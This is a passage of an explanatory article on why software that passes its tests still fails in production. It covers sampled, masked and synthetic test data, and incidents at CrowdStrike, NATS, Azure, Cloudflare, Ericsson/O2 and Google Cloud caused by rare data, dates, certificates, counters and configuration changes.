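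Teams therefore test on a sample of the real records, on masked data (real records with personal information hidden), or on synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones). In *An Exploratory Study of How Specialists Deal with Testing* (2019), which covers programs that process continuous streams of records, one software architect says historical data would be ideal, but the team has to use mock data because of secrecy and privacy rules. Fifty-nine of the study's questionnaire respondents used programs that generate test data.

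### How likely a sample is to include a rare record

Suppose the shop has 10 million customers and the team copies a random 1% of them into staging. That gives 100,000 customers, which looks like plenty. But 50 of the 10 million have no postcode, because the sign-up form didn't ask for one in the shop's first month. The developer's new delivery code looks up every customer's postcode and crashes if there isn't one. (Blank fields in a stored policy caused a crash of this kind at Google Cloud in 2025.)

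If a sample takes a fraction f of the records, it misses any particular record with probability 1 − f. It misses all k unusual records with probability (1 − f)^k, so it contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For a 1% sample and the 50 customers with missing postcodes, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so the team will probably test the new code without any of the customers who could make it crash.

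| Unusual records in production (k) | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The team would need to copy nearly 6% of the database to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 customers without postcodes. If only one customer had no postcode, it would need to copy 95%. The tests must also use a copied record without a postcode. If a test opens ten of the 100,000 sampled customers, all ten will almost certainly have postcodes.

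Faults that need two records together are much harder to catch. Suppose the shop once let people register twice with the same email address, and 300 pairs of duplicate accounts remain. A 1% sample has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, chance of containing both accounts in a given pair. The chance that it contains at least one complete pair is about 3%, compared with 95% for 300 records that each cause a fault on their own.

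Sampling breaks links between tables in the same way. If the team samples customers and orders separately, about 99% of the sampled orders will belong to customers missing from staging. The team can avoid this by sampling customers first and then copying all their orders, but that still separates duplicate accounts.

The formula assumes a random sample, and a sample chosen for convenience can be worse. A team that copies only last month's sign-ups will miss the customers without postcodes, because the form has required a postcode for years. Old records often follow rules the program no longer enforces, and an old database may contain counters close to their maximum value.

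A better method for a small team is to choose some records on purpose. The developer can search production for the longest, shortest, blank and oldest values in every column. For a table with 40 columns, this adds at most 160 records to the sample, and it would certainly include a customer without a postcode. But it wouldn't find unusual combinations of ordinary values, because there are too many combinations to search one by one.

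### What masking does to a surname

Suppose the shop masks its data by replacing every surname with six random plain letters. The masked records look realistic and work well for most tests, but masking has removed variation in the real surnames that could expose faults.

| Real surname | Masked surname | Fault that the test can no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Tavomi | A form that rejects names shorter than three letters |
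| O'Brien | Rekula | A database query that treats the apostrophe as the end of the name |
| Müller | Bosane | A field with room for six bytes, when the ü takes up two |
| Featherstonehaugh | Wilode | A delivery label with room for 15 letters |
| Blank | Padire | A program that crashes if a customer has no surname |

A larger sample does not help here. Masking all 10 million customers produces 10 million surnames with six plain letters, so k is zero for every fault in the table, and so is the probability of finding one. Masking can also break links between tables. If the program picks new random letters each time, Ms Ng may become Tavomi in the customer table and Huneko in the orders table, and a search that matches the two by surname will find no match.

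The shop could instead replace each letter with another and keep the length, accents and punctuation, so that O'Brien becomes something like K'Tmzqa. It could also use the same replacement everywhere. All five faults would then still show up in tests, but the masked data would protect people less well, because anyone who knows the shop's only customer with a 17-letter surname could find her record. *Towards Constraint Logic Programming over Strings for Test Data Generation* (2019) warns that it is hard to guarantee that nobody can reverse anonymisation. This is a serious legal risk in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any record that someone could still trace to a person, even if the company calls it anonymised.

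Researchers have measured how much k-anonymity, a popular method of masking data, harms testing. The method makes records less specific until each one matches at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. With k = 7, the shop might replace postcodes with regions until each customer shares their region, age group and sex with at least six others. If the delivery code adds a ferry charge for certain island postcodes, no masked customer will have one of those postcodes, so the tests will never run that part of the code.

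In a study of programs built around databases, Grechanik, Csallner and Fu found that anonymizing the test data with k-anonymity (k = 7) cut test coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, from more than 70% to less than 30%. Tests can't expose a fault in code they never run, so a drop this large is a serious concern. Coverage doesn't measure how many faults the tests miss, though, because tests can also run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

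The loss from anonymisation depends partly on the method. *kbe-Anonymity* (Lucia, Lo and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that takes account of how the program behaves, and reports that it kept enough coverage for testing on three Java programs. Three programs are too few to show that it would work on a large commercial system. *Camouflage* (Clause and Orso, 2011) describes a tool that starts from an input that has caused a failure and produces a different input that causes the same failure, so that developers can debug it without seeing the customer's data. This is useful because developers may be unable to reproduce a customer's failure from anonymised records (Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues, 2024). However, the tool helps only after someone has run into the fault.

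### Records that a program invents

Synthetic data avoids most of the privacy problem if the generator never sees a real record. It can also include cases that production data lacks. *Towards Constraint Logic Programming* notes, for example, that production data never contains future dates, which a test may need. But a generator produces only what its rules allow. If the developer writes a rule that every customer has a postcode, the generator will never create a customer without one, and she has probably made the same assumption in the delivery code.

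*The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how test data falls short in the Estonian government's online services. Each institution keeps its own records and shares them with others over a common network. The institutions also keep test versions of their systems, but these mostly hold records left over from tests of their own software, so the data is often incomplete or describes impossible situations. Records from different institutions often don't match, and a test person in one register may not exist in another. Developers can order specific test records by email, but staff usually create these by hand, which is slow, expensive and prone to mistakes.

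Test records also go out of date. Testing a program that pays a benefit to parents of newborns requires a record of a newborn, and a fixed set of invented families soon has none. Tammisto and colleagues therefore looked for ways to generate realistic data without using real records, and then to keep it changing as real data does.

A search for ways to generate test data found 1,013 publications. Of the 75 read in full, 37 met part of the need and none met all of it. Only 14 could work without real records, existing test data or the program's source code. Nine of these came closest, lacking only a way to update the data over time. Only two of the 37 addressed updating. The search covered only academic databases, so it may have missed commercial tools, but it gives little support to the idea that a team can simply generate a substitute for production data.

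A generator can also learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues, 2024), which involved the Norwegian tax administration, reports that a neural network produced representative and highly accurate data in preliminary experiments. Such results depend on the examples. Tammisto and colleagues note that one study from the same Norwegian research effort trained its model on a test version of the national population register, which held artificial records whose statistics differed greatly from those of the real register. A later study trained on 100 days of production data, which gave it better examples but again required access to real records.

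Behjati and colleagues call production data "perhaps the gold-standard" for testing. It is the best data available for finding faults that existing records can trigger, but records that production had never contained caused two large failures, one in a security product and one in air traffic control.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and Windows computers around the world crashed.

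A detection rule is a record with a list of fields. Each field holds either a pattern, which Falcon compares with a value describing what is happening on the computer, or a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a mismatch in the number of fields went undetected in every test.

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file declared 21 fields for these rules, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
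2. The automated tests used 12 fixed test cases. The people who chose the data for them had put a wildcard in the 21st field of every rule, so Falcon never had to look at the missing value.
3. A stress test then passed in a test environment with a variety of operating systems and workloads. It deliberately used a rule that matched any value, in order to put as much strain as possible on the system.
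4. The first rules of this type went to customers on 5 March and three more updates followed in April, according to a copy of CrowdStrike's summary published by the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe. These all had wildcards in the 21st field too, and they worked.
5. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules. One of them had a real pattern in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

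CrowdStrike used a program to check new rules against a definitions file before release. The file wrongly listed 21 fields, so the program approved a rule that failed in production. Checking data against a written description can't reveal errors in the description.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the mismatch differently, saying that the sensor (the part of Falcon on each computer) expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. The two accounts are compatible because the new rule contained patterns for 21 fields, but the sensor's code had values for only 20.

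A staging environment with every rule that customers had on 18 July would still have missed the fault, since none of those rules used the 21st field. More test cases of the same kind would also have missed it. The tests needed 21 rules, one for each field, with a real pattern in that field. CrowdStrike now runs such tests for every type of rule.

An even simpler test would have been to load the new rules on a Windows computer before release. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type with one sample rule, but did not run every later rule through the code that would read it. Falcon crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rules covered, so a test machine in normal use would very probably have crashed soon after receiving the file. The company now tests every new rule and releases rules gradually.

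CrowdStrike also fixed the code. The program that builds Falcon now checks that the number of values matches the number of declared fields, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. The length check protects the computer from a faulty rule that nobody has thought to test. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

### UK air traffic control, 28 August 2023

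NATS, which controls air traffic over most of the UK, had processed about 15 million flight plans with its current system before one caused the system to fail. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the flight plan was valid and that the airline had submitted it correctly.

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named places along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adds more waypoints before it passes a plan to NATS, so the NATS system received both the airline's original list and a longer one. The system had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace.

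1. The system found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It searched the longer list for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original list.
3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was also in the original list, so the system accepted it.
4. The DVL in the original list was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass about six hours before it reached the UK. The system now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it.
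5. To avoid sending bad data to controllers, the system disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and data feed in a separate room, which protected NATS against broken equipment but not against a record that broke the software.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, and could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. Engineers restarted the system several times, but the same plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. About four hours after the failure, NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers realized the plan had to be taken out of the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. About 2,000 fewer flights than expected operated in UK airspace that day. The Civil Aviation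 Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the review panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Duplicate names alone did not cause the failure. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and the system had handled duplicates before. NATS's own investigation report lists six conditions that all had to be met for the failure to occur. For example, one of the two waypoints had to be close to the point where the aircraft left UK airspace, and the airline's own list had to leave out the real exit point. The flight operated regularly, but its exact route varied with each day's circumstances and had never before met all six conditions.

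NATS had tested the system on many historic and simulated flight plans. More than 400,000 test plans included some with other kinds of duplicate waypoints, but none with this combination. If one plan in 15 million has the combination, 400,000 random plans include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/15,000,000)^400,000, or about 2.6%. A 95% chance would need about 45 million plans, which is roughly 15 years of traffic. The rate comes from a single event, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but even at ten times that rate, the test would probably have missed the combination.

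NATS and Frequentis Comsoft concluded that nobody could reasonably have found the fault before release. This holds for tests that use random or historic flight plans. It is less convincing for the testing as a whole, because NATS had given Frequentis Comsoft a guide that covered duplicate waypoints, and the company mistakenly left that logic out of the code. A tester working from the guide could have written a flight plan in which the same waypoint name appeared both before and after the UK. The review panel expected Frequentis Comsoft to test the code against the design and NATS to check the result. It recommended that NATS review how it assures the quality of its software.

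The panel also argued that the system should have set the bad plan aside and carried on with the others. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so it was safest to stop. Stopping did protect safety, and NATS recorded no safety incidents as a result of the failure. But in June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the problem plan through the original 2018 software, which sent it to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest. That version had the same fault in its search for the exit point, but a separate check caught the nonsensical result. When Frequentis Comsoft rewrote that part of the software in 2021, it left out the check. NATS didn't know the check had existed, and none of its test plans could show that it was missing.

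## Why do dates, clocks and counters cause failures that tests never reach?

The flight plan that stopped the NATS system would have stopped it on any day, but other faults appear only on a particular date or after software has run for months without a restart. Tests rarely reach them because a test normally uses today's date, lasts minutes or hours, and starts on a newly set up machine.

The usual safeguards are also weak against these faults. Every machine reaches midnight at the same moment, so a backup fails together with the machine it protects. A canary release that runs for a week in November cannot reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February.

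### The leap day at Azure

Azure rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers although many share one physical server. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) explains how one line of date arithmetic took healthy servers out of use.

Each virtual machine runs a small program called the guest agent, which connects to a host agent on the underlying server. The guest agent first creates a certificate, a digital file with start and end dates, which the host agent uses to encrypt passwords and other secrets.

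1. The guest agent made each certificate valid for one year, and calculated the end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. The agent could not create the certificate, so it shut down.
2. The host agent waited 25 minutes for a connection, then restarted the virtual machine. The new guest agent failed in the same way.
3. After three failures, or 75 minutes, the host agent reported the server as faulty. Its designers had assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would send an error message, so silence had to mean broken hardware.
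4. The control plane moved the server's virtual machines to healthy servers. Each move started a new guest agent, which failed too, and so the healthy servers also ended up on the faulty list.
5. When a cluster of about 1,000 servers had too many on the list, the control plane stopped all automatic repairs and updates there and left the rest to people.

The trouble began at 4:00 pm Pacific time on 28 February, which was midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Virtual machines that were already running had their certificates and kept working. But Microsoft happened to be installing new versions of the agents in many clusters. The new versions needed new certificates, and those clusters reached the limit at 5:15 pm. Developers found the bug at 6:38 pm. At 6:55 pm Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before.

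The repair caused a second outage. Seven clusters were only partly updated, so engineers decided to return them to the old host agent with a corrected guest agent. They tried this on one server, where the virtual machines started and looked healthy, and at 2:47 am they installed it on every server in the seven clusters at once. The package included a networking component written for the newer host agent, so every virtual machine in those clusters lost its network connection. The test on one server had not checked the network. Microsoft reported all services healthy at 2:15 am on 1 March.

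Testing the date calculation with 29 February 2012 as input would have found the original bug in milliseconds, whereas a test that used the current date would have passed on 1,460 days in a row, from 1 March 2008 to 28 February 2012. Microsoft promised better tests for date bugs and tools that search source code for them. Searching suits this fault because adding one to a year is easy to recognise in code.

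### A lookup that took less than no time

Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to UTC to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. Most computers count every day as exactly 86,400 seconds and have no number for an extra one, so many set their clocks back and repeat a second. Strowes writes in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* that leap seconds trigger little-tested code and always expose bugs.

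One such bug affected Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic to other businesses' websites, at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017. Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* traces it to a program that looked up the addresses of customers' servers. The program could send each lookup to several internal machines and favoured the faster ones. It measured their speed by subtracting the time before each lookup from the time after it.

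Lookups normally took a few milliseconds. If the clock went back a second during a 4-millisecond lookup, the program recorded a duration of −996 milliseconds. It averaged many measurements, and a few like this made the average negative. The program then passed the average to a random-number function that stops with an error if its input is negative, and the customer's lookup failed.

At its peak, the failure affected about 0.2% of DNS queries and less than 1% of web requests to Cloudflare. The fix changed one character so that the program discards its record of a machine's speed if the clock goes backwards. Engineers tried it on one machine at 00:55 UTC and in one data centre at 01:03, and the effects ended everywhere by 06:45.

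Computers usually have two clocks. The wall clock gives the date and time, and can jump when corrected. The monotonic clock has no date but only goes forwards, so it is the right one for measuring durations. Go, the programming language Cloudflare used, did not offer programmers a monotonic clock at the time.

A staging system running through the same leap second could easily have missed the bug, because triggering it can take production load as well as a rare date. Suppose a test machine handles one 4-millisecond lookup a second. The chance that a lookup is in progress when the clock jumps is 0.4%. A machine handling 2,000 such lookups a second would have about eight in progress at any moment.

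### The certificate inside Ericsson's software

Websites and servers also use certificates like Azure's to prove their identity, and other programs refuse a certificate after its end date. Expiry failures therefore happen on dates that were set in advance, often years earlier.

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software from the network equipment maker Ericsson. The British mobile operator O2 used the software to keep track of customers' connections. The resulting outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ericsson's programmers had hardcoded the certificate into the software itself, so O2 could not simply replace it.

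The Japanese operator SoftBank lost its 4G service at 1:39 pm local time, nine minutes after the certificate expired. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the software had been in operation for nine months, and that operators in 11 countries had outages at the same time. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reports that the fault affected only two versions of the software. SoftBank went back to an older version and restored service in under four and a half hours. O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a working fix, then brought customers back in stages to avoid overloading the network.

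Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its obligations. O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find this kind of error, nobody had told the company about the hardcoded certificate, and Ofcom did not think further precautions would have been feasible. That is fair to O2, but Ericsson could have checked much more easily, because a short script can list every certificate in a package with its end date, without a test network. Ofcom now expects operators to get assurances from suppliers about how they manage certificates.

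Expired certificates still cause outages, even at companies experienced in managing them. On 31 August 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers could not reach their email. Born's *EX1464935* (2026) reports that error messages named an expired internal certificate, and IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-365-Ausfall wegen abgelaufenem Zertifikat* (2026) adds that Teams and SharePoint were also affected. Microsoft attributed the fault only to an authentication component, so the certificate is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

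Some certificates expire long after any test programme has ended. Google's Chromecast devices, which play video on televisions, stopped working when a certificate from 2015 expired after ten years, according to Sectigo's *Company Outages Infographic* (2026). Sectigo sells certificates and has an interest in publicising such failures.

A future date can also cause failures long before it arrives. On 1 December 2025, some browsers rejected new certificates from the issuer GlobalSign. IsDown's *SSL errors occur for TLS certificates issued on December 1* (2025) reproduces the company's status notice, which attributes the problem to certain 2027 logs. These logs are public registers in which issuers record certificates by the year they expire. The longest certificates then lasted 398 days, so one issued that day would expire on 3 January 2027. GlobalSign had probably just begun to rely on the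 2027 logs for large numbers of certificates, 13 months before 2027 began.

### Will shorter certificates cause more outages or fewer?

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on their rules, voted in April 2025 to shorten the lifetime of the certificates that public websites use. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers and all four browser makers in favour, none against and five issuers abstaining. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the steps, and the last column below is calculated by division.

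| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Fewest renewals a year for 100 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 92 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 183 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 365 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 777 |

The ballot's main purpose is security. A certificate records who controlled a website on the day of issue, and that information becomes less reliable with time. Browsers also can't depend on the systems that cancel bad certificates early. The ballot mentions more reliable automation only as a side benefit.

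That side benefit matters most for testing, because a staging system that runs for three months will go through at least one renewal under the 47-day limit, while under the old limit it might have had to run for more than a year. Engineers who renew certificates every few weeks also know who does it and how, and renewing by hand 777 times a year is impractical.

If one renewal in 100 fails, 100 certificates cause about one failure a year under the old limit and nearly eight under the new one. To keep the number of failures the same, the failure rate per renewal has to fall by a factor of about eight and a half. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it considered the last step too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that websites without automation might give up encrypted connections.

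Automation can also fail. SSL Dragon, another certificate seller, points out that a web server can keep presenting its old certificate until somebody restarts it, even though the renewal program's log records a success. ISNIC, Iceland's domain registry, had a related failure on 2 July 2026. Its *Web site down for 20 minutes* (2026) reports that an error during an upgrade left certificates wrongly installed on one of two load balancers, so roughly half of all requests failed. Checking the website from outside after each renewal would catch both problems.

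Brief outages at certificate issuers should pose little risk to companies that renew automatically. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically, stopped issuing them for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). Existing certificates kept working. A program that replaces a 47-day certificate after 31 days has 16 days to try again, so a failure would reach customers only if nobody noticed it for two weeks. The move to 47-day certificates probably lowers the risk for companies with monitored automation and raises it for those that still renew by hand.

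The new limits apply only to certificates for servers on the public internet, so companies can still give internal certificates any lifetime. The limits would probably not have covered the certificate in Ericsson's software.

### Counters that run out

Computers often store a whole number in 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. If one bit records whether the number is negative, 31 remain, and the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. Adding one to a counter at that value makes it overflow, which may produce a negative number or an error. How long a counter takes to overflow depends on what it counts.

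| What the program counts | Time until the counter overflows |
|---|---|
| Microseconds | 36 minutes |
| Milliseconds | 24.9 days |
| Hundredths of a second | 248.55 days |
| Orders, at 1,000 a minute | About 4 years |
| Seconds | About 68 years |

An hour's test would expose the first of these. The second would get through AWS's usual rollout of four or five business days.

A safety directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's journal of regulations, warned that a counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Each unit would then switch itself into a safe mode. If the four main units had started together, all four would switch at once, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The directive does not name the counter's unit of time, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second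 would overflow after just over 248 days.

Boeing found this fault in laboratory testing, so tests can reach such faults if engineers look for them. The directive required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, so an aircraft that missed one switch-off would still be below the limit at the next, after 240 days. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software.

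Microsoft's email program Exchange Server failed on 1 January 2022 because a version number based on the date had become too large to store. Exchange checks messages for malicious software using files that describe known threats, and the version numbers of these files begin with the date. My TechDecisions (2022) reports that the first number of the new year was 2,201,010,001 and that Exchange tried to store it in a signed 32-bit variable. Such a variable can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The highest number possible for 31 December 2021 was 2,112,319,999, so every test in 2021 with a current file would have passed. Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) confirms that the version check crashed the scanning software and left messages waiting in queues.

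Unix time, which many systems use internally, counts the seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit variable can hold this count only until 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. The Register's *How the NYE leap second tripped up Cloudflare* (2017) notes that the danger is to systems that have not changed to 64-bit numbers. These systems can fail before 2038, because a program that calculates an end date ten years ahead will pass the limit in January 2028.

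Databases can also run out of numbers. On 8 November 2018 the project-management service Basecamp could not save anything new for almost five hours. It numbered every user action in one table, and the numbering had reached its limit of 2,147,483,647. Basecamp (2018) admits that the outage was avoidable. The programming framework it created and uses had switched to 64-bit numbers by default in 2017. Engineers were already enlarging the table when it filled up, but they had misjudged how fast it was growing.

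It is easy to overestimate how long a counter will last. Suppose a table has 2 billion records, gains 5 million a day and has 147 million record numbers left. At that rate the numbers will last 29 days, but if the rate has doubled since anyone last measured it, they will last less than 15.

Basecamp could check its repair on staging, but not how long the repair would take in production. Basecamp's running account of the day shows that the team diagnosed the problem at 7:29 am and had tested the change on a staging database by 7:52. The production table was enormous, so the team expected the change to take an hour and 40 minutes. It finished at 10:56, about three hours after it began, and checking eight databases took until 12:22 pm. A year later, Let's Encrypt was unable to issue certificates for nearly five and a half hours. Its *2019.11.17 Autoincrement maxed out* (2019) explains that a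 minor table had run out of IDs in the same way.

### Giving a test a false clock

Programmers can test dates with little effort if they plan for it. The shop's delivery code can get the time from a separate clock component instead of reading the computer's clock directly. The component returns the real time in production and whatever time the developer chooses in a test. She can run the code as if it were 29 February, 31 December or a second before a certificate expires, all within a few milliseconds.

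This affects only code that uses the component, and a third-party library may read the computer's clock directly. On Linux, tools can intercept a program's requests for the time and return a false one, but they generally fail with programs written in Go, such as Cloudflare's, which get the time in a different way.

The remaining option is to change the clock on whole machines, and this is where most of the difficulty lies. Suppose the shop sets its staging environment to 20 January 2038:

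- Every certificate in staging has expired, so the servers refuse to talk to one another.
- Machines that check their time against an outside service set their clocks back to the present.
- The payment company's test connection is still in 2026 and rejects requests from the future.
- Customers' sessions, discounts and cached results all expire at once, which would never happen if the years passed normally.

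When a team sets staging's clock forward to 2038, tests fail for many reasons, and an engineer has to work out which failures would really happen that year. The team can make the test workable by disconnecting staging from outside systems and issuing new certificates with later dates, but staging then resembles production even less than before. This difficulty gives some support to Ofcom's view that O2 could not reasonably have done more, since a mobile network depends on a great many outside systems.

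Moving the date forward also doesn't advance a counter that measures running time, because such counters normally follow the monotonic clock, and it doesn't add records to a database table. A tester can instead set these counters close to their limits and let them run. A count of hundredths of a second that starts at 2,147,483,000 overflows in about six and a half seconds. Basecamp could have seen in staging what happens when record numbers run out by creating one record numbered just below the maximum. Linux developers start the kernel's 32-bit tick counter at a value that makes it overflow five minutes after a machine starts, so code that can't handle an overflow tends to fail on a programmer's own machine.

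## Why do tested systems fail when something they depend on changes?

A program can also fail because somebody changes something it relies on, such as a setting, a stored record or another program that supplies its data. This can happen even if the program's own code hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

Suppose the online shop's developer adds code for a surcharge on island deliveries. The code runs only when the price list contains an island entry, and so far the list has none. She installs the code on one server, then on all 2,000, and watches for a month. Nothing fails, because no server has run the new code. Then somebody on the pricing team adds the first island entry but leaves the amount blank, and every server crashes. Even a rollout ten times slower would not have tested the surcharge code, because the price list would still have had no island entry.

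The pricing team thought the blank amount meant no charge, but the delivery code required a number. Both teams' programs could have passed thorough tests, because no test ran the delivery code on the pricing team's list.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Customers use Google Cloud's services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A program called Service Control checks each request against policies, including the quota that limits how much the customer may use. Every region runs its own Service Control with its own policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy changes between regions almost instantly.

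Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report on how Service Control failed.

1. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty lines needed a policy change to trigger them, so they ran in no region.
2. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy went into the regional databases. Some of its fields were blank by mistake.
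3. The policy reached every region within seconds.
4. Service Control read the policy, reached the new lines and tried to use a value that was not there. The code had no error handling, so the program crashed.
5. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Google (2025) reported the next day that the failure lasted three hours and affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Virtual machines that customers were already running kept working. GitLab, which hosts other companies' software projects, rated the effect on its own services as severity 1 and counted 2 hours and 56 minutes of impact, according to *Incident Review* (Kyrala, 2025).

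Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code already had a "red button", an emergency switch to turn it off, but it took 40 minutes to finish applying the switch everywhere. Recovery took longest in the large Iowa region, where the restarting programs overloaded the policy database.

Google says that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, but this is true only if the staging system also had a policy of the new kind. Without one, the faulty lines would not have run even with the flag on. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, also stresses that the fault depended on data, which is why the gradual release never triggered it.

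A flag could have limited the damage in production, since Google turns flags on region by region, starting with its own internal projects. If the flag had still been off in most regions on 12 June, those regions would have ignored the blank fields. But Google had released the code two weeks earlier and might have turned the flag on everywhere by then.

Google also promised to copy policy data between regions gradually, with time to check it. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks what new problems this might cause, and whether a future outage will come from regions holding inconsistent data. The risk depends on the data. An hour of disagreement between regions does little harm if a customer's quota is falling from 1,000 requests to 500, but it could do serious harm if Google is withdrawing a stolen password.

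Google had a similar failure on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change affected the service that filters unsafe content for all its Gemini AI models. The change enabled a code path that failed on certain requests, and customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes until engineers restored the old configuration, according to Google Cloud (2026).

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers run a proxy, a program that passes requests between visitors and customers' websites. Part of the proxy, called Bot Management, estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. Its machine-learning model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds this feature file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

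Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how a change to database permissions stopped the proxy.

1. Cloudflare builds the file from a cluster running the database software ClickHouse. A main database called "default" offers tables that cover the whole cluster, and a second one called "r0" holds the underlying tables on each machine.
2. A program that asked for a list of columns used to see only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to "r0" as well, so that the cluster could limit each user's queries more precisely.
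3. The query that built the feature file gave a table's name but not the database's name. It now returned the columns from "r0" too, so features appeared more than once.
4. The file grew to more than 200 features. To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for no more than 200, and it normally used about 60.
5. The newer version of the proxy had no way to recover from an oversized file. It stopped with an error, and visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

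The limit had looked generous at more than three times normal use, but Prince's figures do not quite explain how the file passed it. He writes that the file doubled in size, which would raise the count only from 60 to 120. He also writes that the change "more than" doubled the rows, but the count would have had to more than triple to exceed the limit.

Cloudflare's older proxy had no such errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away real visitors. Monitoring that counted only error pages would have missed this.

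### Why the errors came and went

The errors stopped and started because engineers were gradually updating permissions on the ClickHouse cluster. Every five minutes, a query produced a new file, which was bad if the query ran on an updated part of the cluster and good otherwise. Each bad file broke the network until a good one replaced it. With a quarter of the cluster updated, about three of the twelve files in an hour would be bad, and with three quarters updated, about nine would be. Once engineers had updated the whole cluster, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

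The engineers suspected an attack because internal faults don't usually repair themselves every few minutes. Large attacks had also been frequent, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 the team stopped the production of new files, and at 14:30 it sent out an older file that was known to work.

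The timeline in Prince's account puts the first customer errors at 11:28. The main outage lasted just over three hours, and everything was working again by 17:06. In a repair plan a month later, Cloudflare (2025) gave the length of the main outage as about two hours and ten minutes and did not explain the difference.

The permission change went out gradually but still broke the whole network, because it affected a file that was distributed everywhere. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because a sudden, constant failure soon after 11:05 would have pointed more clearly to a recent change.

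### An emergency switch, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte through a gradual rollout. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

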